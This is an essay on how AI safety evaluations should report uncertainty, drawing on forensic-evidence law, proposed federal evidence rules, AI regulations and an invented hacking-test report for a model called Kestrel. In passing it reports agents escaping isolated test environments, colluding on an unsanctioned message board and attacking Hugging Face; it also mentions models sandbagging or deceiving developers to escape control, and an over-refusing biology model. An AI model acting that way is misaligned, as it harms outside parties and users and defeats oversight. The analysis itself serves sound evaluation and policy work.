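One objection is that nobody knows how much worse a catastrophe would be than a delayed release. If it is a million times as bad, the limit is one in a million. No test can show that a model's risk is below that, so the rule gives the same answer for every model and can't help decide whether to act. It can still help decide which action to take, because some safeguards are far more expensive than others.

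### Who should set the threshold?

Forensic scientists say that the expert should report the evidence and somebody else should decide what to do. The case for separating these roles is stronger for AI developers, because they evaluate their own products. A company pays for most of a false alarm through lost sales, but a catastrophe would fall mostly on other people. Suppose a false alarm costs a company $10 million, while failing to act on a real danger would cost the company $100 million and everyone else nearly $10 billion. Counting only its own losses, the company should act when the probability of catastrophe is above 9 percent, but that threshold drops to 0.1 percent if it counts everyone's losses. An honest evaluator who used the company's costs could therefore report "below the threshold" for a model that the public would want stopped.

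Reporting the evidence also lets readers apply their own thresholds. They can compare a factor of about 1.97 with a limit of 1.5, 2 or 3, whereas a report that says only that the factor is "not yet" 2 restricts them to the company's limit.

There is also a good case for evaluators interpreting their results. A board that receives a virology score of 0.81 and a median expert rating of 2 has no way to turn them into a probability of disaster. The people who spent weeks with the model can make the best guess. Outsiders are even less able to judge the risk when the company has removed most of the evidence. Evaluators who decline to interpret their results may also be avoiding blame.

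The two sides are partly arguing about different judgments. Estimating how probable the danger is requires expertise, and evaluators should give their estimate, as a range if necessary. But evaluators have no special authority to decide how much worse it is to miss a real danger than to raise a false alarm, because that depends on values and on who gets hurt.

Whoever sets the limit should do it before the results arrive. Anthropic's August report lists changes to two of its thresholds since the previous report, one for automated research and one for novel weapons. A company can have good reasons to reword a threshold that no longer fits the technology. But when it does so as its models approach the threshold, readers can't tell whether the models remain below it only because it changed.

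### What precaution costs

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 expanded biological safeguards although it had concluded that neither model crossed the CB-2 threshold. gentic.news sees this as a flaw in the thresholds. When the only threshold marks extreme danger and the evidence is uncertain, evaluators will tend to conclude that a model has not crossed it. With intermediate warning levels, uncertain evidence would be enough to trigger a response. Google DeepMind already sets alert thresholds below its danger levels for this reason.

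Acting early also does harm, however. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the general version of the model, Claude Fable 5, refused so many harmless questions about biology that Anthropic cut its blocks by about 85 percent two months after release. Anthropic kept the blocks on virology and toxicology. Some of the people refused were presumably working on vaccines or crop diseases, and delaying such work can also lead to deaths, even if nobody can identify the victims. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a way around the blocks for biomedical researchers, in which vetted organizations can apply for the less restricted model. This makes false alarms less harmful and so justifies acting on weaker evidence, but small laboratories may find it harder to get through the vetting.

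Evaluators can also label too many results inconclusive. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second level of concern about models manipulating people. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and measured success against simulated people. Those are good reasons to distrust the score. Still, the result should raise the board's estimate of the risk at least slightly, because a model that could manipulate real people would very probably score high. The exception is if harmless models score just as high.

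Precaution also reduces the incentive to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic writes that it may spend less time on that question where safeguards are already in place. That saves effort, but the company's claim of low risk then depends on the safeguards, which have error rates too. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, according to the August report, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had been switched off for 11 months, in 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. The contractors were probably much less likely than the public to include a terrorist, but the February verdict had assumed protection that part of the system didn't have.

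How well a safeguard works can matter more to the decision than how dangerous the model is. Suppose a catastrophe would cause 1,000 units of harm. Using classifiers means losing 1 unit and would prevent 90 percent of the harm, while holding back the model means losing 20 units and would prevent all of it. The classifiers are worth using once the probability of danger exceeds 1 ÷ 900, or about 0.1 percent. Holding back the model instead means losing 19 more units to prevent another 100 units of harm, so it is worthwhile only if the probability exceeds 19 percent. If the classifiers would prevent only half the harm, that threshold falls to 3.8 percent. A board that believed the danger to be 10 percent likely should therefore release the model with classifiers if they would prevent 90 percent of the harm, but hold it back if they would prevent only half.

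## What do courts and regulators ask of a test result?

A company board may have to act on weak evidence because waiting is dangerous. A judge deciding whether a jury may hear an expert has the narrower task of checking that the expert's method is reliable. Regulators have mostly required AI developers to publish their test results and have set few rules about how reliable those results must be.

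### The judge as gatekeeper

For most of the twentieth century, American courts admitted scientific evidence if specialists in the field generally accepted the method. That left the decision largely to the people who used it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess reliability themselves. It suggested that they consider what lawyers now call the Daubert factors:

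- whether people can test the method, and have done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the relevant field generally accepts it

A judge can weigh these factors as the case requires, and no error rate is automatically too high. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), it extended the judge's review to experts who rely on skill and experience. Fingerprint comparison is therefore subject to review even if it is called a skill rather than a science, though the judge may choose which factors suit it.

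Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets four requirements for expert testimony. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. Judge Curiel excluded the San Diego DNA result under the fourth requirement. Nobody disputed that the software worked on mixtures from up to five people, so the issue was whether it had been reliably applied in that case. State courts have their own rules, but most follow some version of *Daubert*.

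Since December 2023, Rule 702 has explicitly required the party offering an expert to show that the testimony "more likely than not" meets the rule's requirements. The Supreme Court had set that standard for admissibility in 1987, but the rule did not state it. Jesse Furman, a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had treated the requirements as questions of weight. They admitted the expert and left the jury to discount any weaknesses.

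The 2023 amendment was also aimed at overstatement, and judges must now check that the expert's opinion itself stays within what the method can support. The amendment's official note tells forensic experts to avoid claims of absolute certainty, or of "a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", if their method is subjective. It also advises judges to get an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

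"More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that the testimony meets the requirements, not how likely the expert's conclusion is to be right. A judge could properly admit a fingerprint exclusion from a method with a measured false negative rate of 7.5 percent, as long as the examiner didn't claim a lower rate.

### Firearms evidence in *Abruquah*

A Maryland jury convicted Kobina Abruquah of the 2012 murder of his roommate. A firearms examiner had testified, without qualification, that bullets from the scene came from Abruquah's revolver. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), the Supreme Court of Maryland voted four to three to order a new trial.

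The majority accepted that examiners can reliably say whether the marks on a bullet are consistent with those a particular gun makes. It found that the studies did not support the stronger claim that this gun had fired these bullets, partly because of the unresolved dispute over how to count inconclusive answers. Borrowing a phrase from *Joiner*, the majority said there was an "analytical gap" between the studies and the testimony.

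The majority was right about the gap. The likelihood ratio of about 109 from the FBI and Ames study is useful evidence, but it doesn't justify ruling out every other gun. The replacement wording, "consistent with", is too vague. It gives a juror no idea how many other revolvers would have left consistent marks, and it could describe evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 or 2,000.

Other courts have disagreed about whether to admit firearms identification. Earlier in 2023, a Chicago judge barred it from a trial altogether in *People v. Winfield*, while the federal appeals court in Denver upheld its use in *United States v. Hunt*. In 2025 the Oregon Court of Appeals went further than Maryland, holding in *State v. Adams* that prosecutors had not shown the examiners' method to be scientifically valid.

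As in Maryland, judges often admit a method they doubt but restrict how the examiner may describe the result. In *United States v. Glynn* (2008), Judge Jed Rakoff let a firearms examiner testify only that a match was "more likely than not". Critics object that milder wording doesn't make a claim better supported if nobody has shown the method to be reliable. Saying "more likely than not" also requires prior odds, which the examiner didn't have.

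The restrictions may not affect jurors much either. Brandon Garrett, Nicholas Scurich and William Crozier tested several court-approved phrasings in *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (2020). Only the weakest made much difference to verdicts. In that version, the examiner said just that he could not exclude the gun.

Limiting an expert's opinion makes sense when studies support the weaker claim but not the stronger one, which is how the Maryland majority described firearms evidence. It makes much less sense as a compromise over whether to admit a method that nobody has tested properly.

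### Opinions from a machine

Rule 702 covers people who testify as experts. In September 2026, CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reported that an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit had used ChatGPT to help create his report. The rule already addresses this in federal court, because lawyers can question the expert about what he relied on.

Courts have difficulty with a program's result when no witness understands the program. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. Bellin says no evidence rule squarely prevents such testimony.

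Furman's committee drafted Rule 707 to fill the gap, but **the rule is not law**. The 2025 text, reproduced in National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025), applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if the same evidence would have to meet those requirements when presented by an expert. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's example, an AI diagnostic report that concludes a doctor missed a disease. The committee voted 8 to 1 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting.

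The committee then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its agenda book (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Few people liked the draft. Above the Law noted that class-action lawyers and in-house counsel, who seldom agree, both objected. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A witness quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) complained that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit algorithms. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.

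Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. Some wanted to wait and see how AI develops. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Grimm and Grossman (2026) supported several features of the draft. Paul Grimm is a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman co-directs the Canadian project to build a detector for courts.

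### The May 2026 redraft

The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general and requires reasonable notice to the other side. To address the worry that the rule would invite parties to do without experts, it would ordinarily require a party to provide one to explain how the system reliably produced the output. A judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate, only in "exceptional circumstances."

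The definition of AI may still be too broad. It comes from a 2020 statute and includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, so a simple formula for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend would seem to qualify.

The draft note that accompanies the rule is more useful than its text. Judges would usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
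- whether anyone has validated the system "in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand"
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it
- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why it works

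Suppose the police run a blurred night-time image through a facial-recognition program that its maker tested on passport photographs. As in the San Diego case with its possible sixth contributor, those tests would provide little evidence about the error rate on such an image. Access matters too, because an opposing expert who cannot run the program can only criticize its maker's documentation.

Some systems reach results that nobody can explain. The draft note advises judges to find most of these systems unreliable. Under the note, an expert can overcome that presumption by explaining how the developer trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. PCAST took much the same view of fingerprint examiners.

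Bellin would rather extend the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI. Hearsay rules generally bar a witness from repeating what another person told her outside court, and judges would use the established exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit. Furman's committee had doubted that these rules fit, since the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's approach would at least stop the police officer from repeating ChatGPT's verdict unless an exception applied. But the exceptions developed around human speakers, and a court would still need error rates to decide whether a program's statement should qualify for one.

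The committee decided in May not to publish the redraft for comment until technology experts had examined it at the fall meeting. According to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), that meeting, held in Boston on October 15, opened with a panel on fabricated evidence that included people from OpenAI, Meta, NIST and several universities. The meeting did not put a new rule into force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version of Rule 707 could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

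### Recordings that may be fake

Rule 707 concerns output that everyone knows came from AI. The committee has a separate working draft, Rule 901(c), for items that one side says AI fabricated. It has not approved that draft either.

At present, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and testimony from a witness who recognizes the voice often meets that standard. Under proposed Rule 901(c), someone who challenged the recording as a deepfake would first have to present evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication", not just make the accusation. If the challenger succeeded, the party offering the recording would have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. The witness's recognition of the voice would not ordinarily be enough to do this, since a good fake could fool her.

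A detector's alert might not meet the first requirement by itself. If 1 recording in 100 is fake, only about 15 percent of alerts from the detector described earlier are correct, and a reasonable jury could hardly find fabrication on that basis. But if other evidence had already raised the probability of a fake to 20 percent, the same alert, with a likelihood ratio of 18, would raise it to 82 percent.

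Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's rules, has proposed a list of such evidence, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the record of who held the file, and the absence of the original. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight items concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording. At the October meeting, OpenAI's Shira Anderson said she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. If she is right, the file's history will matter even more, which will favor whoever controls the records.

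The committee has held the draft back because few judges have faced the problem. Only 15 judges in the survey mentioned earlier reported a deepfake challenge, though more than half of those asked did not reply. One judge described a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material and prosecutors obtained an indictment. They later dropped the case, and the fabrication became public in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction.

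Nobody has established that AI produced the Texas material. That exposes a weakness in the draft, which raises the standard only for items that a party says generative AI fabricated. A forgery made with ordinary editing software would face the lower standard, even though it would mislead the jury just as badly.

### Evidence about a developer

When prosecutors offer a facial-recognition match, the court needs to know whether the program's output is accurate. In a lawsuit against an AI developer, a test of the developer's model may be evidence of what the model could do or what the company knew. Rule 707 would seldom apply in such lawsuits, because people design and interpret evaluations and would normally testify about them. A log of the commands an AI agent ran is AI output, but it is a record of events rather than an opinion.

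Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts in its search for incidents. If a company sent an engineer to court to report that such a search had found only four incidents, and she did not know how often the model missed incidents, she would be much like a police officer repeating a match reported by a program.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could depend on evidence about what the company knew. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation that August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. California sued on November 16. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state calls the attack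 a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Whether the attack was foreseeable depends partly on what OpenAI's earlier tests had shown. If even a crude test had shown a few agents escaping their test environments in the spring, that would be good evidence that the company had been warned, though poor evidence of how often agents escape. A test that found no problem would help OpenAI only if it could have detected this one, which Anthropic's audits before its own incidents could not have done.

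Whether a court admits the document also depends on who offers it. Under the federal hearsay rules, a plaintiff can generally use a company's own published statements against it. A company that offers its system card to prove that its model was safe would ordinarily need a witness who can defend the tests, because the card is the company's own statement made outside court. California state courts apply similar rules on this point and must also exclude speculative expert opinions.

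### A system card under Rule 702

Suppose a developer's head of evaluations testifies in federal court that, according to the tests in the system card, the model could not have given a novice substantial help in making a virus. A judge would find more support for the score than for the conclusion:

| Daubert factor | "The model scored 60 percent" | "It could not have helped a novice" |
|---|---|---|
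| **Testing** | Anyone with the questions and the model can repeat it | Few trials have compared scores with laboratory results |
| **Review** | Researchers have published many benchmarks | Outsiders often see only a summary |
| **Error rate** | Evaluators can calculate a margin of error | Nobody has measured the false negative rate |
| **Standards** | A written protocol can fix the set-up and grading | The company sets the threshold and can change it |
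| **Acceptance** | Evaluators widely use such tests | Experts disagree about what low scores prove |

The judge should probably admit the score with its margin of error and exclude the unqualified conclusion. The analytical gap is larger here than in *Abruquah*, where the studies had at least counted examiners' mistakes on known bullets. Letting the witness say that the score was "consistent with" a harmless model would repeat Maryland's compromise, and the phrase would be just as true of a dangerous model that evaluators had tested badly. The witness could be more precise if the tests allowed it. After 20 failed attempts at a task, for example, she could testify that the success rate with that set-up was unlikely to exceed 14 percent.

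Judges tend to trust research more when the expert did it for reasons other than the lawsuit. This favors the developer, because evaluators usually finish a system card before anyone sues. The developer's financial interest in a good result would not normally lead a judge to exclude the expert's testimony, but the other side could question the expert about it.

The plaintiff's expert would face the same difficulty if she argued that a score far above the experts' average proves the model was dangerous. The company's lawyers could cite Active Site's laboratory trial, in which high-scoring models gave novices no large advantage. She would need evidence about this model, or one much like it, to link the score to the harm.

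### What regulators require

Courts examine a test only after someone has sued, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers tests done before a model's release. Developers can sign the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For models that pose the most serious risks, signatories must carry out "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations and work to prevent tests from failing to bring out a model's full capabilities, including when the model deliberately underperforms.

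The code has the strongest provisions on uncertainty of the four sets of rules compared here. When developers decide how much risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that accounts for the limits of their assessments. The code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is very close to an error rate, as one example of what to consider. But it does not set a maximum error rate or require a study to measure one. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may do so in words alone. A developer could therefore comply by calling a risk "low", which would be ambiguous in the same way as Anthropic's labels.

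The code also requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" in addition to the developer's own, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. The first exception is risky because someone has to judge whether the two models are similar enough. Developers send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see only a summary.

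California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must summarize their assessments, the results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The law does not require developers to report a margin of error, a false negative rate or how hard the evaluators tried to bring out the model's abilities.

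The law does forbid a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk". This could become its most important rule on uncertainty, because a true statement can mislead by leaving out doubt. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" is a possible example. A court would have to decide whether the omission of the company's private doubts was material and concerned catastrophic risk. Even then, the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

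SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, which could help outsiders count the dangers that evaluations missed. But most of the incidents it defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation designed to elicit hacking, so a developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether the exception for evaluations covers agents that hack someone outside the test.

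New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers record their tests in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Those records would have been far more useful to a court or an opposing expert than a summary, but the amended act follows California's approach instead. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. Faster reports are useful in an emergency, but they will contain less about why the tests missed the problem, so somebody will need to follow up.

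Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If auditors check only that a developer followed its own framework, the developer could pass every year with a test that misses half of all dangerous models. Auditors who reran a sample of the tests with better prompts and more attempts could find out whether the published scores were too low, but not how often the developer's conclusions were wrong.

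## What should a report to a decision maker contain?

The laws on frontier AI mostly let developers decide how much of a test's uncertainty to report. Researchers and government institutes have written voluntary standards that go further, but none covers everything a board or a judge would need.

### Four standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models, drawn up after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and nonprofits. To meet them, a developer must state, for example, which version of the model it tested, how it elicited the answers, how well human experts did and what results would have changed its conclusion. It must also report any notable disagreements and how long its staff had to consider the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues think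 outsiders can't properly check a report unless it fully meets every criterion. Even a report that meets them all may describe a bad test, because the criteria cover only the reporting. They also don't fully cover uplift studies.

In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2). Its three parts cover choosing a test, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability a goal of testing alongside accuracy. Comments closed on March 31, but the guide still appears to be a draft, and government institutes in other countries were citing the January version in July. In November NIST released a second draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which covers uplift studies and is open for comment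 until February 22, 2027.

*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on automated tests. The network consists of institutes that test AI, and its ten members include Britain, Japan, Kenya, the United States and the European Union. The guide recommends that evaluators report a margin of error, explain why the test measures what they want to know, and mention any signs that the model recognized the test. They should also improve their prompts on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another. As a starting point, the guide suggests keeping only 20 to 30 percent of the questions for the final score. On a 100-question test, that could leave 25 questions, and a score of 60 percent would have an interval of 41 to 77 percent, compared with 50 to 69 percent for all 100. The guide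 acknowledges that the number of questions matters more than the percentage, so evaluators with a short test should write more questions.

The network's guide does not cover how to interpret results. A companion guide by ISED, Canada's industry ministry, covers some of this, including limitations and conflicts of interest.

Developers often ignore new forms, so *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automatically collects published scores instead. The system flags missing test settings, measures how complete the documentation is, shows who reported each score, and compares scores from different sources. Readers can choose a version for researchers or one for policymakers.

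The table compares the standards that are past the draft stage. The entries for Evaluation Cards describe its four checks.

| | STREAM | International network and ISED | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interval** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Known error rates** | Only agreement between graders | Only checks on automated graders | No, but it flags conflicting scores |
| **Conditions of validity** | Yes | Yes | Partly, by flagging different set-ups |
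| **Rival propositions** | Partly, as scores that would rule a capability in or out | No | No |
| **Defined conclusion words** | No | No | No |
| **Conflicts of interest** | Partly, as graders' employers and the developer's role in making the test | Yes, in ISED's guide | Partly, by showing who reported a score |

None of the STREAM criteria requires evaluators to report how often their conclusions are wrong, or to admit that this is unknown. A developer could therefore meet every criterion and still call a risk "low" without defining the word.

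### How much developers disclose

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) graded three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, chosen from among the most detailed available. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its best-documented test. Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. None of the three gave an example question, fully described its elicitation or specified what results would have overturned its conclusion.

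All three graders had helped design STREAM, though they invited the companies to object to their grades. The reports also came out before the standard did, so the grades don't show whether developers would follow it now.

OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 had both scored 59 percent on a virology test, which suggested no progress. It had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models on the version it recommends, in which they must find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, an improvement that the easier version had not shown. Reed and colleagues note that SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But a warning that the easier version might not distinguish between strong models would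 have helped readers.

AI tests in general are also poorly reported. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5 percent were missing at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one organization had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold about half the time. Different prompts or settings may explain many of these differences, but readers can't tell when nobody has reported the settings.

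### A model report, and the same result overstated

In this invented example, a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can take over at least 10 percent of small businesses' computer networks, given ten attempts at each network. It hires an outside team to test its new model, Kestrel. The table compares a one-page report to the board with an overstated version.

| | Sound report | Overstated report |
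|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Can Kestrel take over at least 10 percent of small-business networks in ten attempts each? The rival answer is that it can take over fewer. | Does Kestrel have dangerous hacking abilities? |
| **Test and effort** | Kestrel made ten attempts at each of 40 practice networks, with safeguards off and up to eight hours per attempt. Two engineers had spent four weeks improving its prompts and tools on 15 other networks. It had taken over one network after five attempts at each and two after ten, so more attempts might succeed. | Experts tested Kestrel extensively. |
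| **Result** | Kestrel took over 2 of the 40 networks, or 5 percent (95 percent interval: 1 to 17 percent). Human professionals took over 26. | Kestrel failed in 99 percent of 400 attempts. |
| **Link to real harm** | The evidence is weak. Three earlier models took this test and then, with permission, attacked ten real companies. The model that had scored 30 percent got into two companies. The two that had scored below 10 percent got into none. | The practice networks were realistic. |
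| **Error rates** | Nobody has measured how often this test misses a dangerous model. In a blind exercise, the team found 9 of 10 hacking skills that others had hidden in models. | – |
| **Conclusion** | The test does not settle the question. The team thinks it unlikely (20 to 45 percent) that Kestrel can take over 10 percent or more of such networks. One of its five members puts the chance at 60 percent. | Kestrel is below the danger threshold. |
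| **What would change it** | Before the test, the team agreed to report "above the threshold" if Kestrel took over 8 or more networks, and "below" only if it took over none. | – |
| **Expiry** | March 1, 2027, or sooner if the developer retrains Kestrel, gives it new tools or publishes its weights. | – |
| **Payment** | The developer paid a fixed $300,000. It read a draft and removed two technical details but could not change the conclusion. | Independent evaluators did the testing. |

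Every sentence in the overstated report is defensible. But suppose the board thinks that missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, so it should act if the probability of danger is above 10 percent. The sound report gives a probability of 20 to 45 percent, so the board should add the safeguards, but after reading the overstated report it would probably release Kestrel without them.

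**Question.** No result could prove the overstated version wrong, because "dangerous" could mean almost anything. The sound version gives a number that the developer chose before the test. Stating the rival answer also makes the team consider how likely they would be to get the same result if Kestrel were over the limit.

**Test and effort.** The team improved its prompts on networks separate from those it used for the score, as the International Network recommends. The board also learns that the count was still rising when the team stopped.

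Four of the 400 attempts succeeded, all on the same two networks. The developer's limit allows an attacker ten attempts, so the team should not compare it with the success rate for a single attempt. If the team treated every attempt as separate evidence, that rate would be 1 percent, with an interval of 0.4 to 2.5 percent, and would look safely below 10 percent. The interval for networks is wider because there were only 40 of them.

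**Link to real harm.** The interval accounts for chance variation in which practice networks the team built, but not for whether those networks resemble real ones. Only the attacks on real companies provide evidence of this, and three models are too few to show that a low score means little danger.

A report should give the evaluation method's error rates and how uncertain they are. If a method finds 9 of 10 skills deliberately hidden in a model, that is encouraging, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 60 to 98 percent, and planted skills are only a stand-in for skills hidden in practice.

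**Conclusion.** "Unlikely" and its range come from the American intelligence scale. If every success rate from 0 to 100 percent had seemed equally plausible before the test, taking over two networks in 40 would leave a 21 percent chance that Kestrel's true rate is 10 percent or more. The team's range goes higher because better tools might help Kestrel. Exactly two takeovers in 40 are only about twice as probable at a true rate of 5 percent as at 10 percent, so the result is weak evidence for the lower rate over the higher one.

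The report should state which results would change its conclusion. With 40 networks, the whole interval would lie above 10 percent only if Kestrel took over at least 8, and below 10 percent only if it took over none. Even a fairly safe model, able to take over 2 percent of networks, would have only a 45 percent chance of taking over none of the 40. If Kestrel took over 5 of 100 further networks, the interval for all 140 would end just below 10 percent. The board can compare the cost of that extra testing with the cost of the safeguards, as long as the team fixes the number of new networks in advance.

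A report should give its results an expiry date, because people often find ways to get more out of a model after its release. For the same reason, STREAM requires developers to predict how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months. An expiry date goes further, because once it passes, the developer has to pay for a new test or stop relying on the old one.

The report should disclose how the developer paid the evaluation team and whether the developer could edit the draft, because describing the team as "independent" conceals both. A fixed fee removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, though the team may still hope for another contract.

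One page is too short for everything STREAM requires, such as an example task and a description of how the team prompted the model. Those details belong in an accompanying technical report, where the board's advisers can check them.

### "The details are too dangerous to publish"

Some details of these tests could help an attacker. Questions and answers about making a weapon partly serve as instructions, and a list of successful jailbreaks would let anyone repeat them. Published questions can also leak into later models' training data, and ISED thinks evaluators may have to withhold a large share of a test to prevent this.

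However, this justifies withholding the questions and methods, not the uncertainty. An attacker would learn almost nothing from Kestrel's interval or the team's error rate or fee. ISED recommends giving the public enough to understand the result, allowing trusted bodies such as governments more sensitive information, and giving the developer the detailed findings it needs to fix weaknesses. For Kestrel, the developer would learn exactly how the model took over the two networks, while the public could read the whole page.

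Evaluators can also publish part of a dangerous question. McCaslin and colleagues give an example with the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps blacked out, which still shows readers how much detail the question requires. If a developer has to withhold material completely, they suggest showing it to an outside body, such as a government institute, and printing that body's statement in the report.

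When an outside body reviews evidence in private, readers have to trust that body, which is why NIST's reviewers declined to look at DNA laboratories' studies that way. Stating only that an institute "reviewed the evaluation" would add little, so the report should specify what the institute saw, whether it reran anything, what the developer refused to show it, and whether it agrees with the conclusion.

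### "Nobody on the board will understand it"

Leaving out qualifications doesn't help a board understand the evidence, even though many readers misunderstand qualified conclusions, as the study of Dutch judges and detectives showed. In the Kestrel example, leaving them out would mean that the evaluators had decided for the board that a chance of 20 to 45 percent was acceptable.

A better response is to check what the decision maker has understood. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that she write a Personal Understanding Statement before deciding. In it, she must claim an adequate understanding of the system and its surroundings, the argument that the system is safe, the decision itself, and why she faces this decision and not some alternative. On each topic, she supports her claim by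 showing that she can reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise.

A short test on the Kestrel report might look like this:

| Ability | Question to a board member | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Reason** | Why doesn't a score of 5 percent put Kestrel below the limit of 10? | With only 40 networks, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17 percent. |
| **Explain** | What would you tell a customer about the result? | Kestrel took over two of 40 practice networks, and we don't know how it would do against yours. |
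| **Predict** | What if attackers made 100 attempts at each network? | Kestrel would probably take over more of them, and this test doesn't show how many. |
| **Challenge** | How could the conclusion be wrong even if every figure is right? | Real networks may be easier to attack than the practice ones. |
| **Revise** | What result would make you drop the extra safeguards? | No more than 5 takeovers in 100 further networks, if the other evidence stayed the same. |

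Barrett and colleagues let a board member who can't calculate an interval rely on someone else's understanding if she can explain why that person deserves her trust, for instance because an outside statistician repeated the calculation. She also lists what she doesn't understand and whether her decision depends on it. She may not need to know how the practice networks work, but if she doesn't know whether the safeguards were off during the test, she should find out before she votes.

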